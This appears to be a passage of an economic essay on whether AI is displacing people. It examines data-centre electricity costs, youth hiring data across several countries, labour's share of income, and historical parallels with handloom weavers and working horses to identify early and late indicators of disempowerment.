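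None of the estimates of data centres' effect on electricity prices up to 2025 is large compared with the effects of other factors. USAFacts calculates that residential prices rose by 27% between 2021 and 2025, but by only about 7% after inflation, and that states with more data centres did not see larger increases. (Electricity crosses state borders, so this comparison could miss some of the effect.) An earlier Berkeley Lab analysis attributed most of the rise to ageing grids, gas prices, storms and wildfires, and state energy policies. In June 2026 a policy lab at Rutgers University answered "Mostly Not. Yet." to the question in the title of *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026).

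Data-centre growth could still raise household electricity costs. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (2026) models 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, they add 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs, or $164 a year for the household in the table. About two-thirds of that comes from wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. If developers are allowed to build new gas plants near the data centres, the increase drops to 0.92 cents. In a national model from North Carolina State University, data centres and cryptocurrency mining raise wholesale prices 6–29% by 2030, according to Ariedo (2026), in *Data Centers May Have A Frustrating Effect On Your Power Bills*.

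### Who gains and who loses from higher prices

Higher wholesale prices have already moved money from power buyers to power station owners. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centres added $34.4 billion to what buyers paid for power between 2021 and the third quarter of 2025. Of this, $21.8 billion covered the cost of generating more electricity, and the other $12.6 billion was extra profit for power station owners. More than half of that profit arose in regions where regulators tie prices to costs, so it should eventually return to customers. The remaining $5.6 billion or so, earned in competitive markets, went to power station owners and not to AI firms, which also pay the higher prices.

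Lower-income, rural households may bear a disproportionate share of the cost, according to a study reported in CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* in November 2026. The income result would be unsurprising, since an extra $35 a year is ten times as large a share of a $20,000 income as of a $200,000 one. The rural result is harder to reconcile with the MIT finding, because cooperatives serve much of the American countryside and their prices did not rise. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centres are not systematically located in poorer communities, so any extra burden on the poor probably comes from how they pay for electricity rather than from living near data centres.

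Households could also lose if the AI boom ends. In the earlier example, the utility spent $400 million a year on new equipment for the data centre. If the data centre closes, $1.4 billion a year of fixed costs is spread over the original 10 billion kilowatt-hours, and the remaining customers' price rises to 19 cents, higher than it ever was while the data centre was running. Utilities recover such costs over decades. Customers could do nothing to prevent this loss after the utility built the equipment, so for them it would be committed from that day, unless the rules made the data centre's owner pay for the equipment.

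### Farmland

Data centres take up little land compared with farming. At 5 acres per megawatt, a generous allowance for a large site, the 38.9 gigawatts of planned projects in Texas would cover about 195,000 acres, or 0.16% of the state's roughly 125 million acres of farms and ranches. Generating their power could take much more land. Solar panels supplying all of it would cover another 1.1 million acres, nearly 1% of the farmland, assuming 7 acres per megawatt of panels and an average output of a quarter of the maximum.

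Even a small total land use can matter locally. The campaign group Farm Action argues in *Data Center Boom Leaves Rural America Shouldering the Costs* that once large developments enter an area, sellers price farmland by what a developer might pay rather than by what it can earn from farming. Existing owners can sell at the higher price, but it makes starting a farm harder. The result would be a failure of recruitment, with too few new farmers, which would be slow to show up in counts of existing farmers. However, Farm Action describes this mechanism without measuring it, and suburban development has affected farmland prices in the same way for generations. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber expect new data centres to be built increasingly in the most thinly populated places, which would bring them nearer to farms and further from housing.

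### Memory chips

AI firms and households compete for memory chips from the same few factories. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make nearly all of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, laptops and servers. AI chips use a stacked version called high-bandwidth memory, which takes roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte, so a factory gives up about three gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte it makes for AI.

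Ordinary memory became much more expensive in late 2025. That December, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. This is closer to the bidding argument than anything in the electricity data, because a supplier openly left one group of buyers for a more valuable one.

Even so, the industry's history suggests that the shortage is temporary. Memory makers have repeatedly built too much after a boom, and in 2023, two years after the pandemic's chip shortage, they lost billions of dollars because prices had collapsed. New factories take a few years to build, and silicon is abundant. If ordinary memory stayed expensive well after the factories now under construction had opened, that would be evidence of a lasting transfer. The harm would still be milder than with heating or food, since a family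 that can't afford a new laptop can usually keep using the old one.

### What would make a shortage last

The evidence to late 2026 fits temporary shortages better than lasting transfers. The effect on prices is small in Texas, where supply grew, and larger in Virginia, where supply didn't keep up with demand. Queues for grid connections, slow construction and bad forecasts are mainly what hold supply back, and people can address all three.

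A temporary shortage can still last a long time if demand keeps growing faster than new capacity is built. Smith and colleagues' forecast implies that data centres' consumption grows by about 22% a year, which multiplies it by 2.8 in five years. If a power company ordered enough capacity for today's data centres and the plants took five years to build, they would cover little more than a third of data centres' demand when they opened. Builders can avoid this by planning for growth, but they risk paying for plants that nobody needs. For a household that pays high prices throughout, a series of temporary shortages may be as bad as one long shortage.

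A transfer would last only if a physical limit constrained supply. For electricity, the most likely limit is land for generating it, or sunlight, if solar power supplies most of the growth. At the densities assumed above for Texas, the panels to run every US data centre in 2030 would cover about 2 million acres, compared with some 880 million acres of American farmland. If consumption kept growing by 22% a year, the panels would cover an area equal to all that farmland by about 2060. Nobody forecasts this, and nuclear power, panels in deserts and at sea, and more efficient chips would all delay it. But exponential growth uses up even a very large margin within decades, so the present abundance of land is not a permanent answer to the argument.

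The buyers in all of this evidence are firms serving human customers, not AI agents acting for themselves. Data centres also run streaming, online shopping and most of the rest of the internet, so households with higher electricity bills are partly competing for power with services they use themselves. If some of the customers were one day AI agents spending on their own account, the data centres would draw the same power, so electricity statistics would not show the difference.

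## Evidence on jobs, hiring and income

Most households buy electricity, food and housing with wages, so finding work matters more to them than the price of electricity. Employers can shrink an occupation by dismissing people, or by keeping their current workers and hiring fewer new ones. The second method resembles what is happening in Killarney's oak woods, where too few young trees are replacing the old ones.

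Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers, with 2,500 at each age from 22 to 61. Everyone joins at 22 and retires at 62. If employers cut hiring by 30%, 1,750 people join each year. After four years, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 30%, from 10,000 to 7,000, but the whole occupation has shrunk by only 3%, with no dismissals. The total takes 40 years to fall by 30%. Real workers join and leave at every age, but the example shows why researchers looking for an early effect of AI study hiring and young workers.

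### Young workers in American payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026. These firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. The study sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to automation by a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

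Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). In July 2025 the gap was 15%.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Among 35- to 49-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample, so total headcount alone would show a mild slowdown.

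The gap among young workers comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at every level of exposure, and among the young it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates also fell generally, but a gap opened between the most and least exposed young workers. In ecological terms, adult survival has risen while recruitment has fallen.

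Growth in less exposed work has partly offset the loss of jobs among young workers. In November 2022, about 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds worked in the two most exposed groups, so the 11% fall there removed about 6% of the age group's jobs. Growth elsewhere added back about 4%, and total employment at that age fell by 1.9%. The payroll data do not show whether these other jobs lead to careers as good as the ones the young people missed.

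There is some evidence that AI itself is involved. Anthropic publishes data on whether people hand tasks over to its chatbot Claude or use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where people tended to hand over tasks, with no similar fall where they mainly used Claude for help. An occupation one standard deviation higher on the measure of handing over tasks had employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, and the difference shrank steadily with age. Base pay followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, though the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

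### How much of the American gap is due to AI

The exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so some decline was likely anyway. From 2018–2019 to mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points. By November 2022, the fall had roughly undone the boom. The remaining 17 points came afterwards, so the end of the boom doesn't explain them well.

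Education is harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt young graduates. But AI could also hurt graduates in particular, because language models are good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. If so, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

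Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that it is premature to blame AI, because the jobs most exposed to it are often ones people can do from home. Remote work might make firms less willing to hire beginners, who need more supervision. In the ADP data, however, allowing for remote work only narrows the gap from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the two studies disagree mainly because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls.

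The gap is much smaller in a national survey, which is the biggest reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The ADP sample has few very small firms and a disproportionate share of exposed occupations, so the 19% figure may describe larger, established employers better than the whole country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as early descriptive facts, not as an estimate of what AI has caused.

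### Fewer hires and fewer departures in France

The pattern is similar in France. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues combined administrative records of people starting and leaving jobs with a survey of firms' use of AI. They found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen most in the exposed occupations, but total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

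Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that by March 2026, permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen from their November 2022 level by 28% in the most exposed occupations, which include translation and journalism, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. Permanent contract endings in this age group also fell over the same period, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and by 6% in the least exposed.

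Departures also fell, so most of the fall in French hiring did not shrink the young workforce. An exposed occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so it would shrink by only 5 people a year. A less exposed occupation that started from the same numbers would hire 92.5 and lose 94, so it would shrink by 1.5.

Hiring can also fall because fewer people leave their jobs. When people stay, fewer vacancies open up for others to move into, so they stay too. Hiring can slow in this way without AI replacing anyone. That doesn't explain why it fell more in the exposed occupations, and graduates still looking for work are harmed whatever the cause.

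### Countries where the pattern is weaker

Statistics Canada researchers, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). They used labour force surveys of people aged 15 to 64 from January 2006 to August 2026. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for 15- to 29-year-olds fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In the jobs where AI could most easily replace people, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause, hiring should have fallen more in those jobs.

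Hiring in coding-intensive jobs did fall more steeply, from 2.5% to 1.9%. But the rate had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, suggests firms hired too many people during the pandemic, and says American tariffs and rapid changes in immigration and population also make it hard to isolate an effect of AI.

Other Canadian figures look worse for young people. The Bank of Canada found that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations has risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people take longer to find work there, not because more people lose their jobs. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the share of Canadians aged 15 to 24 who have never had a job rose from 21% in 2022 to 26% in 2025. This rise is a direct sign of failing recruitment, but it covers all kinds of work, including jobs that AI hardly affects.

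An effect of AI should be easiest to find where many people use it. In 2025, 35% of Norwegian workers used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15%. Yet Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there, using three methods, found no evidence that AI made young workers particularly vulnerable. In Sweden, a study described in Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) attributes the general fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. It also finds that young people are losing ground in AI-exposed work while employment of older workers rises.

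The table compares the three countries with figures on hiring, departures and employment.

| Country | Hiring of young people | Departures | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (ADP firms) | Fell, and a gap opened between exposed and other occupations | Fell at least as much for the young in exposed occupations | Up about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations |
| France | Down 28% in exposed occupations, 7.5% in the least exposed | Down 23% and 6% | No significant difference at firms that use AI intensively |
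| Canada | Rate down from 3.2% to 3% in jobs vulnerable to AI, and from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with little exposure | No substantial increase | Growth since 2022 regardless of exposure, in general |

The Canadian entry for employment comes from an earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), whose data run to December 2025.

### Call centres

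Call centres should react to AI sooner than most workplaces, because chatbots can already handle many customers' questions and call-centre workers change jobs often. If 30% of them leave each year, an employer can cut its workforce by 5% in two years by leaving about one vacancy in twelve unfilled. Headcount in such an occupation follows hiring closely, so there can be fewer job losses that are already committed but not yet visible.

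Among American customer service representatives, many of whom work in call centres, young workers have still fared worse than older ones. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that employment of older workers stayed fairly stable or kept growing, unlike that of young workers. If older staff also leave often, employers must still be hiring experienced people while taking on fewer beginners. The figures come from the same ADP records as the 19% gap, so they illustrate that result but do not independently confirm it.

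Call-centre employment in countries that answer calls for foreign companies, such as the Philippines, could provide a further test. Lower wages there may delay the switch to chatbots, and companies might move more calls there first to cut costs, so growth over a year or two would be weak evidence. If employment kept rising for many years as chatbots improved, that would be good evidence that chatbots were not replacing this work.

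### When people stop training for the work

Young people may also stop preparing for an occupation before employers stop hiring. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "anticipatory disinvestment" for when people and firms spend less on developing human skills because they expect AI to take over the work.

The expectation that AI will replace skilled workers can be enough to discourage training. Suppose a degree costs a student $150,000 in fees and lost earnings and raises her pay by $20,000 a year, so it pays for itself after seven and a half years of work. If she expects AI to eliminate that extra pay after five years, she expects to get back only $100,000. That gives her a reason not to enroll, even if AI never learns to do the job. An employer can reason the same way about a trainee who costs more than she produces for her first two years.

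Kulveit and colleagues argue that the process reinforces itself, because a shortage of trained people gives firms another reason to use AI. But a shortage also raises pay, which normally attracts students back. The argument therefore holds only if employers respond to the shortage mostly by buying AI rather than by raising pay.

American computing courses are a good place to look for anticipatory disinvestment, because programming is among the work most exposed to AI. If students are avoiding computing because of AI, enrolment in it should fall while enrolment in less exposed subjects holds up.

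Even that would not be conclusive, because students also react to the jobs available now. After the dot-com crash of 2000, enrolment in computer science fell steeply, then rose to record levels after hiring recovered. To distinguish a response to AI from an ordinary cycle, researchers could ask students what they expect, or check whether enrolment recovers when programmers' starting pay and hiring do.

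Most students who decided against a computing degree in 2026 would have graduated around 2030. If employers cannot find enough young programmers then, the shortage will be partly a result of today's pessimism. The number of young people in programming jobs could also keep falling after demand recovers, which would make it harder to identify AI's effect.

### Labour's share of income

Employees' pay and benefits make up about half of US gross domestic income, the Bureau of Economic Analysis's measure of the total income from producing the country's output. Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of about 60%, but it comes from a broader measure that also counts part of what self-employed people earn, so the two numbers do not show a ten-point fall in workers' share of income.

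Relative disempowerment would lower labour's share of income, but the missing young workers can explain little of the fall in that share. In the ADP sample, 22- to 25-year-olds are less than 10% of employees, and 57% of them worked in exposed jobs. If the 19% gap held for the whole country and none of the missing workers had found other jobs, about 1% of employees would be missing. If they earned 60% of average pay, their absence would lower labour's share by about 0.3 percentage points. The true effect is probably smaller, since many of them found other work.

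Labor's share of domestic income had been falling slowly for decades before generative AI. Economists have blamed factories moving abroad, weaker unions, rising housing rents, and the growth of large firms that earn high profits with few workers. Tariffs also lower the share, because the national accounts count customs duties as part of domestic income.

The AI boom can also reduce labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year, and AI chips lose value quickly. If data centres earn enough to write off $500 billion of chips over five years, this adds $100 billion a year to gross domestic income of roughly $31 trillion. Labour's share then falls by about 0.15 percentage points even if every worker's pay stays the same. High profits at chip makers have a similar effect. Workers' pay can even rise while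 labour's share falls, if other incomes rise faster. A falling share is therefore consistent with AI taking income from workers, but also with several less worrying explanations.

### Failing recruitment or a hiring slump

The evidence suggests both a general hiring slump and some further fall in hiring in occupations exposed to AI, though the slump is better established. OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) finds that the labour market for young people began to worsen before large language models, and that current evidence does not show that AI is responsible. Hiring has also fallen in jobs that AI hardly affects. Young people suffer most when firms stop hiring because they are the ones trying to enter the labour market.

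A general slump does not explain why American firms in the ADP sample employed 10% more young people in less exposed jobs and 11% fewer in exposed ones. In France, if the 7.5% fall in the least exposed occupations measures the slump, about 20 percentage points of the 28% fall in exposed occupations need another explanation. AI is a plausible explanation, especially given the American results on tasks that people hand over to Claude. But the Canadian and Norwegian results make it unlikely that AI is already having a large effect on young workers everywhere.

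Even a real failure to recruit young workers might only delay their careers. The ECB (2026) found that euro-area employment of the youngest workers had started to shrink, while employment growth among 25- to 29-year-olds had picked up. Unemployment in the older group was 9.0% in early 2026, almost the same as the 8.9% of three years before. Some young Europeans may be starting work later.

As young workers age, the American data will allow a clearer test of whether they are permanently shut out of exposed occupations. If they are, the gap should move up the age range with them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 18 to 19 points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations among 22- to 25-year-olds. Among 26- to 30-year-olds the gap was 5 to 7 points, and the lower estimate was not statistically significant. By 2030, everyone in the younger group will be at least 26. If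 the gap among them is still near 18 points then, most of those who missed a first job in these occupations will not have got in later.

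## Which measures of human welfare would fall late

In the American occupations most exposed to AI, total employment grew by about 4% while the number of young workers shrank. If AI is shutting people out of this work, hiring is a leading indicator, which changes before the underlying condition does, and total employment is a lagging indicator, which changes only afterwards. Many familiar signs of a healthy society could also lag, including life expectancy and gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use.

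A measure can lag because it counts a stock rather than a flow, averages winners with losers, is cushioned by savings or public payments, or includes the competitor's output.

A stock is everything present at one time, such as all the workers in an occupation, while a flow is what joins or leaves in a year. The number of workers responds slowly to a fall in hiring because most of them joined long ago. Life expectancy lags for a similar reason, even though statisticians calculate it from each year's deaths, which are a flow. Most people who die in a given year are old, and their health depends on decades of earlier food, housing and medical care. Hardship among people now in their twenties might take half a century to show up fully in life expectancy.

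Averages lag when gains and losses go to different people. Suppose a town has 100 households that each earn $50,000. Ninety get a 10% rise and the other ten lose half their income. The average still rises by 4%, and the median, the income of the household in the middle, rises by 10%.

Savings delay a fall in spending. A family that loses a fifth of its income can spend as much as before for five years if it has saved a year's income. Public benefits can keep its spending up for longer, until the government stops paying them.

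Ecologists know that a total can hide losses when it includes the competitors. Stephen Jackson and Dov Sax (2010), in *Balancing Biodiversity in a Changing Environment*, point out that the number of species at a site can rise for a time after a forcing event, because newcomers arrive before the doomed residents vanish. They give a wetland in Indiana as one example. Suppose a site has 100 species, and a change dooms 30 of them but lets in 20 new ones. If two newcomers arrive each year and one doomed species vanishes, the site has 110 species after ten years but only 90 after thirty. A surveyor who did not track the original residents separately would report a gain for the first decade.

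GDP could also fail to show harm while it is happening. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that thrives by traditional measures while more and more of its activity goes into AI operations, such as building vast computing facilities. Suppose that 90% of output goes to people at first, and 10% to building and running AI. If the amount going to people shrinks by 2% a year and the amount going to AI grows by 20%, GDP is about 35% higher after ten years, although people get 18% less. GDP never falls in this example, unlike the species count in the earlier one, which eventually does. Household consumption would be a better measure here because it leaves out investment in data centres.

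### A household that gets richer before it runs out

Rising income can also hide a squeeze on a single household. Suppose its income grows by 5% a year, while the cost of a fixed bundle of food, housing and energy grows by 10%. The bundle takes 30% of income at the start. As a fraction of starting income, the amount left after t years is

e^(0.05t) − 0.3e^(0.10t)

This amount rises from 0.70 at the start to about 0.83 around year 10. By year 17 it is back to 0.70, and around year 24 it reaches zero. (The formula compounds growth continuously. With yearly compounding, the peak is 0.85 in year 11 or 12, and the money runs out just before year 26.)

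The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant, that other prices don't change, and that the household always needs the same bundle and has no savings or outside help. It is not a forecast. The bundle becomes 11 times as expensive in 24 years, whereas American household electricity prices rose by only about 7% after inflation between 2021 and 2025.

The number of years until nothing is left is the natural logarithm of 1/share, divided by the gap between the two growth rates, where share is the bundle's starting share of income. In the original case, this is 1.204/0.05 = 24.1 years. The table gives the dates under other assumptions.

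| Change to the example | Most the household ever has left | Nothing left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83, in year 10 | Year 24 |
| Bundle's cost grows by 8% a year | 1.27, in year 24 | Year 40 |
| Bundle takes 15% of income at the start | 1.67, in year 24 | Year 38 |
| Income grows by 3% and the bundle's cost by 8% | 0.71, in year 4 | Year 24 |
| Bundle takes 60% of income at the start | 0.40, at the start | Year 10 |

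With income growing by 3% and costs by 8%, the household becomes unable to afford necessities in the same year as in the original case, but it has hardly any good years first. Faster growth of both makes the early years more comfortable but doesn't delay the shortfall. The poorer household, which starts by spending 60% of its income on necessities, reaches that point in the year when the original household is better off than ever, so an average of the two would not show that the poorer one can no longer afford necessities.

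Adjusting for inflation does not solve the problem. Statisticians usually weight each price by its share of spending. If they updated these weights continuously for the original household, its real income would be 12% above the starting level in year 10 and would stay above that level until about year 19. In year 24, when the household can buy only necessities, its real income would be only 18% below the starting level. The fall is so small because other goods count for less and less in the index as the household stops buying them.

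The bundle's share of income gives a much earlier warning. It rises from 30% to 39% in the first five years and has reached 50% when the household has the most left over. But a rising share doesn't show that the household will eventually run out, since a bad harvest or a war can also raise it for a few years.

### Handloom weavers

Two past displacements offer a rough test of which measures fall first. Power looms replaced people in Britain who wove cotton cloth by hand, mostly at home, and engines replaced working horses in the United States.

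Machines that made cotton yarn cheap first created a boom in weaving, and some accounts say that weavers earned 40 shillings for a four-day week between 1780 and 1800. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that the rate for each piece of muslin, a light cotton cloth, fell after 1800. It also reports that average weekly pay for handloom weavers fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820 and 75 pence in 1830.

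The number of weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820. It stayed there until 1831, then dropped to 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862. A count of weavers would have shown no decline for 25 years, while their pay fell by more than two-thirds.

Changes in the number of new entrants are harder to date, because these figures include no yearly count of them. The total grew by nearly 2% a year up to 1820, so more people must have joined than left, and in the 1820s enough must have joined to replace those who left. By 1840 this had changed. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner on an official inquiry, who believed that young men were either earning better wages or giving up the trade. He most pitied old weavers with failing sight and limbs who could do no other work.

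The size of the fall also suggests that many weavers left before old age. If nobody had joined after 1831 and people had left only by retiring after 40-year careers, the total would have fallen by just under half by 1850, but it actually fell by 83%.

Recruitment failed late among the weavers, unlike among Killarney's oaks. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and other work was scarce in Lancashire, so people kept joining even as pay collapsed. In work that anyone can enter, rising numbers can be a bad sign, if people are joining because they have lost a better livelihood.

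Power looms can't explain the whole fall in pay. Britain had only about 2,400 of them in 1813, when piece rates had already been falling for more than a decade, and the influx of new weavers probably pushed rates down too. Falling pay was an accurate sign of hardship from the start, but in the early years it was weak evidence that machines were displacing weavers.

Broader measures gave little or no warning. Cotton's share of the British economy rose from about 1% in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13. The industry employed about a third more factory workers and handloom weavers combined in 1820 than in 1806, while their average pay fell from 200 to 108 pence a week. Real wages across the economy were roughly flat, though economic historians still disagree about which price index to use. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the new machines expanded the cotton trade so much that few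 handlooms had reportedly fallen completely out of use.

A weaver's purchasing power was a much better guide. Acemoglu and Johnson cite an 1835 parliamentary committee that calculated how many pounds of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's earnings would buy. The average across the four foods fell from 281 pounds in 1797–1804 to 103 pounds in 1818–25.

Because of fixed costs, the money weavers had left for food and clothing fell by a larger share than their earnings. In 1814 a family of six near Colne, in Lancashire, could earn 52 shillings a week and had 46.75 shillings left after paying for rent, loom repairs and similar costs. By 1829 its earnings had fallen by 80%, to 10.5 shillings, and the amount left over by 87%, to 6.25 shillings. These figures probably understate the loss, because weavers seem to have worked much longer hours to make up for lower rates.

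### Working horses

The purchasing power of an American horse, meaning what its price would buy, reached a 60-year high in 1911. *The Horse Situation*, a 1926 bulletin for farmers in Minnesota Farm Management Service Notes, reports that horse prices began to fall sharply in 1915 and that purchasing power was at a 60-year low by 1925. Breeding responded slowly, and the number of colts raised did not begin to fall steadily until 1917. *Decline of Horses*, a newspaper item from the 1920s, reports that about half as many colts were born in 1924 as in 1918.

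According to the bulletin's replacement test, if a horse lives for 15 years on average, farmers must raise 1,000/15, or about 67, colts a year for every 1,000 horses to keep the number steady. By 1926 they had raised fewer than that for at least six years. In the census, the number of horses and mules under two years old fell by 51% between 1920 and 1925, while the number of older animals fell by only 5.6%.

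The date of the peak depends on which animals one counts. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, dates the decline of farm horses from 1915, but the number of mules grew until 1925. In *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode (2001) find that the combined number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. The number of animals old enough to work peaked at 20.7 million in 1923, although farmers had by then been raising fewer colts for about six years. Fewer than 3 million were left by 1960.

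Some measures changed even later. In 1940, when animals supplied only 35% of the pulling power on American farms, 72% of farms still had at least one horse or mule. Total pulling power never fell, because, like GDP, it included the competitor's output. It rose from 19.5 million horsepower in 1910 to 89.3 million in 1960, while the amount supplied by animals fell from nearly all of it to 3 million.

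Factors other than tractors and cars also influenced these dates. Americans exported nearly two million horses and mules during the 1910s, mostly for war, which kept up demand while reducing the number left at home. High prices before 1911 had also encouraged breeding, so some decline might have followed even without engines.

| Measure | Handloom weavers in Britain | Horses and mules on American farms |
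|---|---|---|
| Pay or price | Fell from about 1800 | Purchasing power peaked in 1911; prices fell sharply from 1915 |
| New entrants | Replaced leavers until about 1831; the young were leaving by 1840 | Fewer colts each year from 1917 |
| Total number | Fell after 1831 | Fell after 1918; working-age animals after 1923 |
| Total output, including machines | Kept growing | Kept growing |

For both horses and weavers, price or pay began to fall first and total numbers much later. The number of new entrants began to fall early among horses but not among weavers, perhaps because a farmer has to feed a colt for years before it can work and so has good reason to consider future prices. A weaver's child could help at the family loom almost at once. Recruitment should therefore fall earlier in occupations that need long and costly training.

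American office work in 2026 differs from both cases in that hiring has fallen in exposed occupations while base pay has followed much the same trend as elsewhere. This may be because salaries are harder to cut. Merchants could lower a weaver's piece rate at any time, and horse prices changed with every sale, but an employer who pays salaries and needs less work done is more likely to stop hiring. British factory workers, who earned a fixed wage, got about 120 pence a week in both 1806 and 1820, while weavers' pay more than halved. Pay may therefore be a poor early indicator for salaried workers, although it was a good one for weavers.

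The horse comparison cannot show how people would respond to a decline. A horse's price is what an owner will pay for it, not an income that the horse can save or spend. Owners also decide how many horses to breed, whereas employers don't decide how many children people have. People can own the machines that replace them, vote for taxes on those machines, or look for other work.

People's complaints can also be an early indicator. Weavers' protests peaked in 1818–19, more than a decade before the number of weavers fell. An uprising followed in April 1826 in east Lancashire, where about 40% of the population were handloom weavers, according to The Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’*. Petitioners have a reason to exaggerate, but Acemoglu and Johnson cite a 1919 history by J. L. and B. B. Hammond that gives supporting evidence from a wide range of people, some of them unsympathetic to the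 workers. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, which may help explain why the warnings had so little effect.

Neither case shows a permanent loss for people in general. Economic historians largely agree that British real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. As a result, many weavers' children and grandchildren found better-paid work. Tractors freed tens of millions of acres that had grown feed for horses, and farmers used the land to grow food for people. The number of horses also rose again. The United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals in 1999, nearly all of them kept for recreation.

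### Which measures to watch

The table ranks nine measures by how early they would probably change if AI gradually reduced people's access to resources. The order is a judgement based on the examples above, and nobody has tested it on AI.

| Measure | Likely order | What could cushion it | Risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-level hiring | Early, especially where training is long or pay is rigid | Jobs in less exposed work | High: it falls in every slump |
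| Price of necessities relative to median income | Early if land or energy becomes scarce; otherwise it may never rise | Subsidies, price caps and public housing | High over a few years: wars, harvests and fuel prices move it |
| Labour's share of income | Early to middle | High pay for the remaining workers | High: rents, customs duties and depreciation also move it |
| Share of assets people control | Early to middle, but gradual | Legal ownership that continues after real control has gone | Hard to judge until someone can measure control |
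| States' dependence on taxes from work | Middle | Taxes on high earners who keep their jobs | Medium: ageing, oil discoveries and tax reforms move it |
| Employment | Late | Lower pay, shorter hours and fewer departures | Medium: it also falls in recessions |
| Consumption | Late | Savings, credit, benefits and spending by the rich | Medium: it also falls in recessions |
| Life expectancy | Very late | Public health care and better medicine | Medium: epidemics and wars reduce it |
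| GDP | Possibly never | AI's own output | High: nearly every fall is an ordinary recession |

The early measures are also the most prone to false alarms, so it helps to read them together. In an ordinary recession, hiring falls, but labour's share of income tends to rise because profits usually fall faster than pay. If hiring and labour's share both fell for many years, a recession would be a poor explanation. If necessities also became less affordable for the median household, people would be losing access to things they need as well as a share of income.

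National figures can miss a decline in one place or occupation, as they did with the weavers. Comparing the cost of necessities with the incomes of particular groups, such as renters under 30 or people in one exposed occupation, would be more informative. But figures for smaller groups vary more by chance, and anyone who checks enough groups will find one that is doing badly.

A late fall in employment or consumption could still matter, because it would confirm that a decline had reached many people and would be harder to dismiss than a fall in hiring. Life expectancy changes more slowly and is harder to interpret. In some fast-growing British textile towns, the death rate rose from the 1820s, about two decades after weavers' pay began to fall, but overcrowding and bad sanitation probably caused much of the rise. Medical advances, including those AI makes possible, could also lengthen lives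 while people's incomes and influence declined.

Control over assets and the share of tax revenue that comes from work measure people's leverage rather than their welfare. Suppose a government raises 60% of its revenue from work and 10% from AI companies. If AI companies then pay five times as much and nothing else changes, the share from work falls to 43%, although workers pay the same amount as before and public services may have improved. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, compares a state funded by AI to one funded by oil. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman. Citizens of those two countries have benefited from oil money while having little say in how their rulers spend it. A fall in the share of revenue from work could therefore be a warning of relative disempowerment even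 if absolute disempowerment never followed.

### Attempts to measure human influence

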